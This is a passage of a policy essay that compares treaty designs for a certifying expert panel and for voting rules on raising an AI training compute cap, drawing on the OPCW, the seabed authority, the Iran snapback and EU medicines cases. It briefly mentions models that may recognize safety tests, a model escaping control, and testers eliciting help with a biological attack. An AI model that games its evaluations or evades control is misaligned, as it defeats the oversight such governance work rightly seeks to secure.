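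Renewable terms weaken this protection, because a specialist who hopes for a second term has a reason to please the governments toward the end of the first. A single term of eight or nine years would avoid this, but it would also keep a poor specialist in office for a long time. The states therefore need some power to remove specialists for misconduct or neglect. Abstentions should count as votes against removal, as they did in the OPCW's Executive Council.

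Governments could also divide the appointments. If each of the twelve nominated one specialist and the national academies of science chose the other three, ten governments acting together would control at most ten seats, still two more than the eight needed for a certificate. If governments controlled only seven seats and scientific bodies filled the rest, the ten would have to persuade at least one specialist they had not chosen to obtain a certificate.

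### The MIRI draft under the same test

Under Scher and colleagues' draft, dismissing the technical head requires the consent of both Washington and Beijing. Neither could force a dismissal by collecting votes from smaller states, as the United States did with Bustani, so in this respect the draft protects its expert better than the Chemical Weapons Convention did.

The protection ends when both governments want to go ahead, because they could replace a reluctant Director-General and let the successor's proposal for a higher cap pass in a single meeting. A recalled Director-General would also have a weaker legal claim than Bustani had, because the draft explicitly allows the Council to recall one.

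Scher and colleagues could reply that no treaty will hold back the two strongest powers once they agree with each other. If the two powers could not replace the Director-General, they would leave the agreement, and the rest of it would collapse, including chip tracking and inspections. This is a good argument against an irremovable Director-General, but not against making the replacement slower and more visible. For example, the draft could bar a successor from proposing a higher cap for the first twelve months. The two governments could still remove an incompetent Director-General, but they would gain nothing quickly by dismissing one for being cautious. The delay would also give other governments and the public time to ask why the previous Director-General had refused.

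### Money, published dissent and a vote the states cannot hold

Bustani told the tribunal that the United States had threatened to withhold its contributions if he stayed. The tribunal did not need to rule on this because it had already found the dismissal unlawful. But the threat would have been serious, since the United States was one of the OPCW's largest funders. If one state pays a quarter of the panel's budget, a reserve of one year's budget, funded by all twelve states when they sign, can replace that state's share for four years. If ten governments stopped paying, the reserve would run out in little more than a year, so it protects the panel much better against one member withholding its contributions than against most of them doing so.

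Publication protects mainly against quiet pressure. If Thiokol's engineers had been able to send their first recommendation straight to the launch director, their managers could still have overruled them, but not without his knowledge. A panel could publish each finding, with the vote count and the minority's reasons, on the day it votes and before any government has commented. It could then change the finding only by a new vote, with a published explanation of the new evidence. Governments could still ask questions, as the European Commission repeatedly did about the drug Translarna, but specialists would find it difficult to reverse themselves when only the pressure had changed.

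Publishing the specialists' names beside their votes is more doubtful. Outsiders could notice when a specialist always votes as their home government wishes, but that government could also see which specialists to pressure. One compromise is to publish the count and the written dissents immediately, and the names after each specialist's term ends.

The strictest safeguard is to bar the states from voting on a higher cap without a certificate. Under such a rule, ICCAT's members could not have set a quota above 15,000 tonnes for 2009. But the rule fails if the same majority can change it. Raising the cap in the example agreement takes nine votes, and if nine votes could also amend the agreement, the ten governments could abolish the certificate and raise the cap on the same day. Amending the agreement therefore has to be harder than raising the cap. An amendment could require the consent of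 all twelve states, or take effect only after a year.

Even then, the rule prevents only an open override. Hardy's refusal to launch without Thiokol's approval in effect gave the company a veto, and the effort that evening went into changing the company's answer. The more a decision depends on a certificate, the stronger the incentive to obtain one by pressuring the experts or appointing new ones. A ban on voting without a certificate is safe only if the experts have protected terms and secure funding, and their dissents are published. Without these protections the ban may do harm, because a government that would otherwise have to override an unfavorable finding openly can instead extract a favorable one and say it followed the experts.

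### Experts who stand to gain

So far the threat has come from governments, but in AI the specialists can also have conflicts of interest. Many of the people best able to judge frontier models work for the companies that build them or recently left one. They may hold shares in a developer, hope to return to one, or depend on one for research funds. A higher training cap would benefit all frontier developers, so a specialist from one company can't avoid the conflict by judging only other companies' models.

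The same problem has come up in European medicines regulation. In July 2020 the European Commission refused to authorize Hopveus, D & A Pharma's treatment for alcohol dependence. The company had asked the CHMP, the EU's expert committee on medicines, to re-examine its negative opinion, and the CHMP had consulted a group of outside experts, one of whom was leading a trial of another company's drug for the same condition. A lower court dismissed D & A Pharma's complaint about this expert, partly because the group had reached its conclusions collectively and the company could not point to anything biased the expert had said.

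In March 2024 the Court of Justice of the European Union annulled the refusal. It held that one expert with a conflict of interest is enough to make the procedure defective, even if that expert does not lead the group, because each member can influence a confidential discussion. The company did not have to prove bias, since outsiders cannot know what the members said. The regulator also could not use a shortage of experts to justify weak rules. According to the court's press release, *Marketing authorisations for medicinal products* (2024), the procedure was also defective because the CHMP should have consulted its standing advisory group on psychiatry, as the company had asked, and not a group assembled for the occasion.

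The judgment also affected the assessment of the Alzheimer's drug lecanemab. The European Medicines Agency discarded advice that another group of experts had given on the drug three days before the judgment, which delayed the assessment, according to Citeline's *Leqembi’s EU Approval Process Delayed Over Advisory Group COI Considerations* (2024). The European Medicines Agency (2024) then revised its rules on interests, effective May 2025. Under the revised rules, an interest is competing if it may affect an expert's impartiality or if people could reasonably think so. Direct interests include employment, consulting, shares and patents. Indirect interests include running a company's trial, receiving its research grants and having a close relative with direct interests in a company.

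The BioMed Alliance (2024), which represents medical societies, warned that the changes might reduce the supply of highly qualified experts and so the quality of the advice. LexisNexis expected the most trouble with rare diseases, where few people are qualified and most of them inevitably do some work for the industry. Frontier AI has a similar problem, except that the experts' interests in the industry are probably larger.

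A strict rule of this kind would make the panel's findings easy to annul. If each of the fifteen specialists had a 5 percent chance of an undisclosed interest, there would be a 54 percent chance that at least one of them had one. Even at 1 percent each, the chance would be 14 percent. The decision that the Court annulled was a refusal, so governments that want to go ahead can also use a conflict rule, by searching for a specialist whose grants suggest a conflict of interest and demanding a new finding. In the example agreement, annulling a refusal would not raise the cap, because there would still be no certificate, but it would reopen the argument. The agreement could require states to object to a specialist within, say, sixty days of the appointment, and allow later objections only over interests that the specialist had concealed.

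The panel still needs what the developers' employees know, so it could question them as witnesses, in writing or at a hearing, and then deliberate without them. This follows the Court's reasoning, which was about influence on a confidential discussion as well as on the vote. Former employees could join after a waiting period of perhaps three years if they had sold their shares. Today, much of their knowledge would be obsolete after three years, but less of it would be during a pause, when the largest models are no longer growing. A ban on working for a developer for some years after leaving the panel would address the worry that a specialist is hoping for a job there.

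### Who lets the evaluators in

Independent specialists can still judge only what they can see. Anthropic and OpenAI both gave outside evaluators a good deal of access in 2026, but no treaty or general law required them to, which is presumably why Amodei asked for legislation. A company that lets evaluators in voluntarily can also decide when they come and what they may look at.

The review at OpenAI shows how much timing matters. METR and Redwood did their work earlier in the year, OpenAI resumed training on October 1, and the findings appeared three weeks later. OpenAI told METR and Redwood that it had fixed the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. A panel whose certificate is required before training resumes would need the right to enter a laboratory when it chooses, run its own tests on the model the developer actually uses, return to check the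 repairs, and publish an unfavorable result without the company's consent. The agreement has to grant these rights, because a developer waiting for permission to train has an incentive to grant them only as far as they help its case.

The panel could not safely publish all its evidence on some of the five conditions. A detailed account of how a company protects its model weights would help a thief, and a record of the prompts that got a model to assist with a biological attack would help an attacker. Scher and colleagues list leaks of sensitive information through verification among the drawbacks of their own proposal. The panel could publish its votes, its reasons and a list of every test it ran, and show the complete file only to a few cleared experts from each of the twelve states.

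If the panel's evidence is secret, governments with strong AI institutes could check its work, but smaller ones would have to take more of it on trust. Secrecy also makes it easier to override or pressure the panel, since a minister who wants to resume can hint at classified evidence the panel has not seen. The agreement could require any state that relies on such evidence to show it to the panel before the vote, under the same confidentiality rules. A government that refused could still argue for a higher cap, but the evidence it withheld would not count toward a certificate.

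## Which rules can settle a disagreement between panel and states?

Suppose the twelve states in the example agreement vote on raising the training cap to 10²⁵ FLOP, and six vote yes, two vote no and four abstain. The increase fails because nine governments must vote in favor, so an abstention has the same effect as a no. It would also fail under consensus, the rule the Executive Council follows in the MIRI draft, because two governments object. It would pass under the whaling commission's rule for changing catch limits, which requires three-quarters of the votes cast, because six of the eight votes cast are in favor.

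Both strict rules keep the cap at 10²⁴ whether or not the panel has issued a certificate. Other rules let the certificate affect the outcome. The best models for these come from deep-sea mining, the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran and EU law on animal feed.

### Departing from the experts with reasons

Farmers used to add the antibiotic virginiamycin to feed to make animals grow faster, and doctors treat some human infections with related antibiotics. *The Precautionary Principle* (Segnana, 2002) recounts how a Danish veterinary laboratory warned that bacteria in farm animals could become resistant to the whole family of drugs and pass the resistance to people. Denmark banned the additive, and the European Commission consulted its Scientific Committee for Animal Nutrition. In July 1998 the committee answered that virginiamycin posed no immediate risk to public health in Denmark and that the Danish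 data did not justify a ban. It said a full assessment would first require measuring how much resistance passes from livestock. Denmark then submitted a study on live rats, which the committee said added nothing new. That December the EU's ministers banned virginiamycin and three other antibiotics as additives.

Pfizer, the world's only producer of virginiamycin, went to court, arguing among other things that the ministers had reached a different conclusion from the committee. The EU's Court of First Instance dismissed the case (court press release, reprinted in Times Higher Education, 2002). According to Segnana, the court held that the committee's role was advisory, but that an institution rejecting a scientific opinion must give specific reasons that respond to it and match it in scientific quality.

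Under the judgment, a government can disagree with experts in two ways. It can dispute their facts if it has evidence about as good as theirs. It can also accept the facts and choose a different level of risk, which the court left to the political authorities because "scientific legitimacy is not a sufficient basis for the exercise of public authority". The ministers had mostly done the second, relying chiefly on the committee's own analysis. Both sides knew that nobody had measured the transfer of resistance. The committee therefore wanted to wait for data, while the ministers thought the gap justified acting. The court agreed that they could act, partly because resistance is virtually irreversible once it has spread.

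Four governments that reject a certificate could argue in the same way. The specimen certificate records that six specialists doubt the finding on control methods because the models may have recognized the tests. The four could accept everything in the file and still say that this doubt is too large for them to accept. They could not rely on suspicion alone, since the court ruled out measures based on conjecture without scientific support.

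*Pfizer* is less useful to governments that want to go ahead after a refusal. The politicians in that case were more cautious than the experts, and the court relied on the precautionary principle, which lets authorities act against a danger before it is proven. That principle doesn't help ten states that want to raise the cap against the panel's finding, and the duty to give reasons would still apply to them. If the panel found that testers had got a model to help with a biological attack, the states would have to repeat the test and publish a different result, or admit that the safeguard fails and explain why they accept the danger. They could cite a rival's new data centers as a reason for accepting the danger, but not as evidence about the safeguard.

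How much this rule restrains governments depends on who reviews their reasons. The Court of First Instance intervenes only against manifest errors and does not choose between competing scientific views. In a parallel case about another of the four antibiotics, it upheld the ban even though the Commission had not consulted the committee on that drug. The ministers could rely on the committee's opinions about the other antibiotics and on reports from national and international bodies. Segnana approves, arguing that scientists should not decide which risks a society accepts. But a twelve-state agreement has no such court, and judges chosen by the governments would probably be at least as lenient.

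The review was also slow, and Pfizer waited almost three years and nine months for its answer. If better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given capability threefold each year, then after a delay that long, a training run at the new cap would produce a model that would have needed about sixty times as much computation when the states voted. A tribunal for an AI agreement would have to rule before the higher cap took effect, perhaps within sixty days.

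A duty to give reasons does not set the number of votes needed, so the example also needs a majority rule. If a simple majority of votes cast is enough, a vote of six to two raises the cap when the panel has certified. Without a certificate, the same vote raises it only if the six governments' reasons pass the review.

### A certificate that changes the majority

The International Seabed Authority licenses mining on the ocean floor beyond national waters. An applicant submits a plan of work, a body of experts called the Legal and Technical Commission examines it, and a Council of 36 states decides. The rule for combining the two opinions is in the Centre for International Law's text of the *1994 Agreement Relating to the Implementation of Part XI of UNCLOS*, which amended the seabed part of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea:

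- If the experts recommend approval, the plan stands unless two-thirds of the Council members who vote reject it.
- If the Council takes no decision within a set period, normally 60 days, the plan counts as approved.
- If the experts recommend rejection or make no recommendation, the Council may still approve the plan, but only with two-thirds of the votes cast.

If all 36 members vote, a plan the experts support needs 13 votes, and one they oppose needs 24. With the example agreement's twelve states, the thresholds would be five and eight.

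The actual rule is more complicated because some Council members also vote in four groups called chambers. Three of these have only four members each: large consumers of the minerals, the biggest investors in seabed mining, and major exporters. The fourth consists of developing states. Rejecting a recommended plan takes a two-thirds majority overall and a majority in every chamber, so two of the four investors can save a plan that the other 34 members want to reject. Without a recommendation, three of the four exporters can block a plan that everyone else supports. The example agreement has no chambers, so the calculation below leaves them out.

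The seabed rule does not count abstentions, so the example vote is six in favor and two against. The cap rises with or without a certificate, because opponents have only two of the six votes (out of eight cast) they need to block a certified increase, and supporters have exactly the six they need to pass an uncertified one. If two of the abstaining governments had voted no, the certificate would have decided the outcome. Six votes to four is 60 percent, which is enough to keep a certified increase but too little to pass an uncertified one.

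This rule gives the experts influence without a veto, so governments have less reason to pressure or replace them than under a rule that forbids any increase without a certificate. Its weakness is that a narrow majority of experts can have a large effect on the political vote. The seabed Commission decides by a simple majority of the members who vote. If an AI panel did the same, eight of fifteen specialists and five of twelve governments could raise the cap against the other seven governments. This is a bigger problem for AI than for seabed mining, because frontier developers need the trust of every state their models could harm, while miners of a single patch of seabed don't need the trust of the whole Council.

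The agreement also sends disputes over the rejection of a plan to the Convention's settlement procedures, but the same clause does not mention disputes over an approval. If an AI agreement used this clause, a state that wanted to train would get a hearing on a rejection, but a state that feared the training would need another way to challenge an approval.

The Council can set a period longer than 60 days, and it may postpone a decision whenever members have not exhausted their efforts to reach consensus. Opponents who cannot get two-thirds against a plan therefore still have some room to negotiate.

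### A certificate that lifts the restriction by itself

The diplomats who negotiated with Iran in 2015 avoided the arrangement that had kept the oil embargo on Iraq in place, under which a single permanent member of the Security Council could block relief. The Council voted unanimously for *Resolution 2231 (2015)* before Iran had done anything (United Nations, 2015). Under the resolution, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency was to report as soon as inspectors had verified a list of actions by Iran. Seven earlier resolutions, most of which had imposed sanctions, would end when the Council received that report, without another vote.

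Until then the old measures remained in full effect and states had to apply them strictly, as the chairman of the sanctions committee reminded the UN Security Council (2015). The report arrived on January 16, 2016, and the resolutions ended the same day, according to a later report to the UN Security Council. The IAEA's *Resolution adopted by the Board of Governors on 15 December 2015* had also provided for twelve of the board's earlier decisions on Iran to end on receipt of the January 16 report.

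Inspectors could directly check the work Iran had agreed to do, which included sending enriched uranium above 300 kilograms abroad and rebuilding a reactor at Arak. It was harder to determine whether all nuclear material in Iran remained in peaceful use, so the Council asked for a separate report on that and did not make the first round of sanctions relief wait for it. Of the five resumption conditions in the example agreement, the one about locating AI chips would suit an automatic trigger fairly well, but the one about control methods would not, because specialists may disagree about whether the tests mean anything.

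The seabed agreement contains a more limited automatic trigger. Early investors could apply with a "certificate of compliance", a factual report on how far they had met their earlier obligations, and their exploration plans then counted as approved. States accepted this for a known group of applicants and only for exploration. With an automatic trigger for stronger AI, they would be giving up their vote on models that did not yet exist.

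In the example, none of the twelve governments needs to vote. The cap rises to 10²⁵ if the panel certifies and stays where it is if the panel refuses, even if all twelve want to raise it.

### A way back to the old restriction

Governments are more willing to accept an automatic trigger if they can reverse it. Resolution 2231 therefore included a snapback. Any state in the deal could notify the Security Council of what it believed was "significant non-performance". The Council then had 30 days to vote on a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted. If no member had proposed one within ten days, the Council's president had to. Unless the resolution passed, the old sanctions returned at midnight after the thirtieth day.

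Because the Council voted on keeping the relief, a single permanent member could bring the sanctions back with its veto, as Resolution 1284 would have allowed for Iraq. The 30 days also left time for a settlement, because the complaining state could end the countdown by reporting that the problem was solved.

Lifting the sanctions had required a report from inspectors, but restoring them required only that one government believe Iran was in breach. The nuclear deal's Advisory Board could give an opinion on the dispute. The Council said it intended to take that opinion into account, but the sanctions would return on schedule whatever the board thought.

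France, Germany and the United Kingdom used the snapback in August 2025. On September 19 the Council failed to pass a resolution that would have continued the sanctions relief, and the sanctions returned on September 27, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Debates Iran Nuclear Programme amid Dispute over ‘Snapback’ Sanctions*, a meeting record from March 2026. All of Resolution 2231, including the snapback, would have expired on October 18, so the three countries had a reason to act on any doubts about Iran before then.

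Russia and China deny that any of this took effect. The Russian ambassador argued in March that the United States had abandoned the deal in 2018 and that the three European states had forfeited the snapback by violating the deal themselves. Iran's representative made a similar argument about the Europeans in September 2026, according to *China, Russia reject pressure on Iran as nuclear dispute returns to UNSC* in the Iranian newspaper Tehran Times. The notification clause refers to participants in the deal, whom the resolution lists by name, but does not specify whether a participant that breaks its own promises keeps the right to complain.

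China's ambassador also told the Council that the resolution had expired on October 18, 2025 and that the Iranian file was closed, according to Tehran Times' *End of the ‘unipolar order’*. This argument is weaker on its own, because the resolution does not expire under its terms if the old sanctions have already returned. The argument holds only if the Europeans had no right to trigger the snapback, and nobody has a recognized power to settle that question for all fifteen members.

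The snapback formally restored the sanctions, but administering them takes new decisions, which Russia and China can block. Council members have not agreed on a chair for the sanctions committee, so the committee cannot work. According to diplomats, the two countries also rejected eight candidates for the panel of experts meant to report on violations. On September 17, 2026, they vetoed an extension of that panel's mandate, although eleven members voted for it (The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring of Iran* (2026)). Britain maintains that the sanctions still bind every UN member. The United States called the panel the Council's main source of impartial reporting on violations.

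An AI agreement could run into the same trouble after a snapback, with some governments insisting that the cap was back at 10²⁴ and others training at 10²⁵. To address this, the drafters could specify who may complain, whether a violator loses that right, and which tribunal rules on whether a complaint is valid. They could also let the mandates of inspectors and specialists continue without a vote, so that no government can disable them by withholding its consent. These provisions would not force a great power to stop training, but they would at least deprive it of a respectable legal excuse for continuing.

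Suppose that the panel's certificate raises the cap automatically, and that one of the two opponents in the example vote complains. If keeping the new cap takes nine votes, six are too few, and the cap falls back to 10²⁴ after 30 days. The snapback then makes the automatic trigger close to double consent, except that laboratories could train for a month before the cap fell. Requiring four governments to complain together would make such a reversal harder, as would requiring the panel to find that a condition no longer holds.

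Developers' activity during that month also needs a rule. Resolution 2231 protected contracts that companies signed with Iran before the sanctions returned, if the contracts were consistent with the deal. A similar exception for AI models would let a developer that trained quickly keep its lead under the restored cap, which would encourage every laboratory to start its largest run on the first day. Without the exception, companies might not invest in training if one complaint could cancel their permission. Storing new models securely until the complaint period ends would reduce the problem.

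### Asking again, asking someone else and moving in steps

Referral back suits a government whose objection is a question the panel can answer. The seabed agreement uses it between the Authority's two political bodies. If the Assembly of all members doesn't accept a recommendation from the Council, it must return the matter to the Council, which must reconsider it in light of the Assembly's views. The clause doesn't limit how often this can happen. The dispute over the muscular dystrophy drug Translarna showed how governments and officials can use referral when there is no such limit.

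Drafters can limit both the number of rounds of referral and the time each one takes. If the states have 30 days to write their questions and the panel has 90 to answer, one round takes 120 days, a third of the specimen certificate's twelve months. On the threefold yearly trend, a run at 10²⁵ FLOP is worth about 1.4 times as much after one round as when the panel signed, and about 2.1 times as much after two, so the answer may no longer fit the question. One round seems enough if the states must put all their questions at once, with a second only for evidence that did not exist during the first. Referral doesn't settle the disagreement by itself, because the states vote again after the answer comes back. If the result is still six, two and four, some other rule has to decide.

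When the first panel and the states disagree, a second panel could decide between them. The earlier calculation used invented error rates of 10 percent for the panel and 20 percent for the states. If the second panel also errs 10 percent of the time and all errors are independent, the risks of false resumption and wrongful delay are both 4.6 percent. Under double consent, they were 2 percent and 28 percent respectively. If the conditions are as likely to be met as not, adding a second panel is better than double consent unless a false resumption does more than nine times as much harm as a wrongful delay.

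The result depends on the second panel being independent of the first. If it reads the same file and always agrees with the first, the two panels outvote the states, and both risks go back to 10 percent. The second panel would need its own testers and its own access to the laboratories. A technical panel also can't answer political objections. If the four governments that abstained think that only two rich states will benefit, a second opinion on control methods won't change their minds.

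A third way to ease a disagreement is to make each decision smaller. The Iran deal followed what its negotiators called a step-by-step approach, and Finke also imagines raising the cap gradually. Raising it from 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ FLOP by at most doubling it each time takes four steps, to 2, 4, 8 and 10 × 10²⁴. The second step would allow a training run as large as DeepSeek-R1's, and the third would allow one as large as gpt-oss-120B's, which Scher and colleagues put at about 5 × 10²⁴. Developers have some experience with models at that scale, though new algorithms would make a new model trained with the same compute more capable.

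Small steps work badly with double consent, where both bodies must approve each one. If the conditions are met, the chance of getting through all four steps at the first attempt is 0.72⁴, or about 27 percent, compared with 72 percent for a single decision. With an automatic trigger and a panel that errs 10 percent of the time, the chance of getting through all four is 66 percent. Small steps also add less protection than they seem to if the panel has a blind spot, because it will probably miss the same flaw each time. A lighter procedure, such as the seabed rule, would make sense for the early doublings, with the nine-vote requirement kept for the last.

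### One vote under eight rules

The table applies each rule to the same vote of six in favor, two against and four abstaining. The EU-type rule is the EU's rule for medicines, with one vote per state and a qualified majority of nine.

| Rule | With a certificate | Without a certificate | Error the rule favors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine of twelve votes, plus a certificate | Cap stays | Cap stays | Wrongful delay |
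| Consensus | Cap stays | Cap stays | Wrongful delay, more strongly |
| Simple majority of votes cast, with reasons for departing from the panel | Cap rises | Cap rises if the reasons survive review | False resumption, if the review is lenient |
| Seabed rule, without chambers | Cap rises | Cap rises | False resumption |
| EU-type rule | Executive decides | Executive decides | Whichever error the executive fears less |
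| Automatic trigger | Cap rises | Cap stays | Neither by design, so the panel's own errors decide |
| Automatic trigger with snapback, nine votes to keep the new cap | Cap rises, then falls back if one state complains | Cap stays | Wrongful delay |
| Second panel breaks ties, nine votes needed | Second panel decides | Cap stays | Neither by design, if the panels err independently |

Under four of the eight rules, the entry is the same in both columns, so the certificate has no formal effect on this vote. The two strict rules require more supporters than there are, even with the panel on their side, while the seabed rule is met without the panel. The EU-type rule leaves the choice to an official, who would probably follow the panel but need not.

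The four abstentions matter more than anything else in the vote. A government might abstain because it has not studied the file, wants to avoid blame at home, or is waiting for an offer. If the rule requires nine of twelve votes, an abstention has the same effect as a vote against. If only votes cast count, it has no effect. The rule for counting abstentions therefore helps one side or the other, which negotiators may miss if they treat it as a technicality.

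### What silence, deadlock and an expired certificate should mean

A default rule determines the outcome when a body fails to decide. Under the seabed agreement, a plan needs the ordinary two-thirds vote of the states if the experts make no recommendation, but a plan they recommend goes ahead if the states don't decide. Resolution 2231 had a similar rule for nuclear equipment that countries wanted to sell to Iran. A commission of the deal's participants had 20 working days, or 30 with an extension, to review each proposed sale. Its recommendation counted as approved unless the Security Council rejected it within five working days.

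Such rules assume that anyone who objects will speak up, which is reasonable for a single shipment of equipment. But if twelve governments stayed silent on a training cap, none of them would have said whether the risk is acceptable, and some might lack the staff to read the file in time. The rules do make a government that objects give some account of itself, because it has to vote no in public and can't block an increase by staying away.

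Someone who fears false resumption will want the cap to stay where it is whenever the states fail to decide. A model that escapes control could do harm that no later vote can repair, whereas the cap can still be raised next year. This default also protects against a flawed certificate that few governments had time to examine. Under it, those who want to train must assemble nine votes.

Someone who fears permanent deadlock will instead want training to resume by default. Suppose the conditions are met, but supporters have only a 20 percent chance of finding nine votes in any one year. On average they would need five years, and there is an 11 percent chance that the cap would still not have moved after ten. By then a state outside the agreement might have caught up, or members might have left. If the default is to resume, opponents must persuade enough governments to vote against the increase.

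The default also affects what governments offer one another before a vote. If the cap stays when talks fail, a hesitant government can ask for compensation for displaced workers in return for its vote. It has less to bargain with if the cap rises when talks fail, because the states that want to resume can wait. Governments will therefore fight over the default when they write the agreement. They may find it easier to settle then, before any of them knows whether it will later want a delay.

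States can also deadlock over rules they have promised to write, and the seabed agreement has a remedy for this. A state whose company wants to begin mining can ask the Council to finish the mining regulations within two years. If the Council misses that deadline while an application is pending, it must still consider the application and provisionally approve it under existing law. The Council therefore can't block mining indefinitely by leaving the regulations unfinished. An equivalent clause for AI would let training resume before its conditions were fully written, which would reward developers for applying early and governments for obstructing the drafting. Finke's five-year deadline invites the same tactic.

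Older arms treaties also show the risk of letting limits expire. By Finke's account, New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear forces, could be extended once by up to five years, and the two governments extended it shortly before it ran out. Russia later suspended its participation, and the treaty has since expired without any finding that its limits had become unnecessary. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 could continue past its minimum term, but notice from any one member would end it for everyone within two years, and Japan gave notice. A pause in AI training that ends on a set date, or whenever one member chooses, can end at a dangerous moment.

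A government can also deliberately keep the panel from ruling by refusing every candidate for it. If training resumes by default, a state that wants to train could do this, wait for the deadline and then point out that nobody had objected. If the pause continues by default, an opponent of resuming could do it to make a certificate impossible. Letting specialists stay in office until their successors arrive would prevent both. So would having an outside authority, such as the president of the International Court of Justice, fill any seat that has been vacant for three months.

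Expired certificates need a separate rule, because developers may already be using the higher cap when a certificate expires. If the cap falls back at once, a laboratory might have to abandon a run that is nine-tenths complete, and that risk would discourage developers from starting runs late in the year. If the higher cap continues, the panel's twelve-month limit has little effect. A middle course would let developers finish runs registered before the expiry, forbid new ones above 10²⁴, and keep the finished models in secure storage until the panel reports. The panel would have to start its review several months before the expiry, or this arrangement would become the norm.

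To address the fears of both deadlock and false resumption, the rules could set different defaults for silence from the panel and silence from the states. If the panel is silent, the cap could stay, because governments would have no technical finding to act on. If the panel certifies and the states are silent for, say, 120 days, the cap could double instead of rising tenfold as proposed, and any larger increase would still take nine votes. In the example, the six supporters would get a cap of 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. People who fear deadlock would have a guarantee that the cap could not stay frozen after a valid certificate. But if algorithms improved threefold in a year when silence doubled the cap, effective computation would rise sixfold. People who fear false resumption would object that a cap which doubles every year without a vote reaches ten times its original level in under four years. Letting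 any seven governments stop a doubling could answer that objection, though the objectors would have to find seven that care enough to vote.
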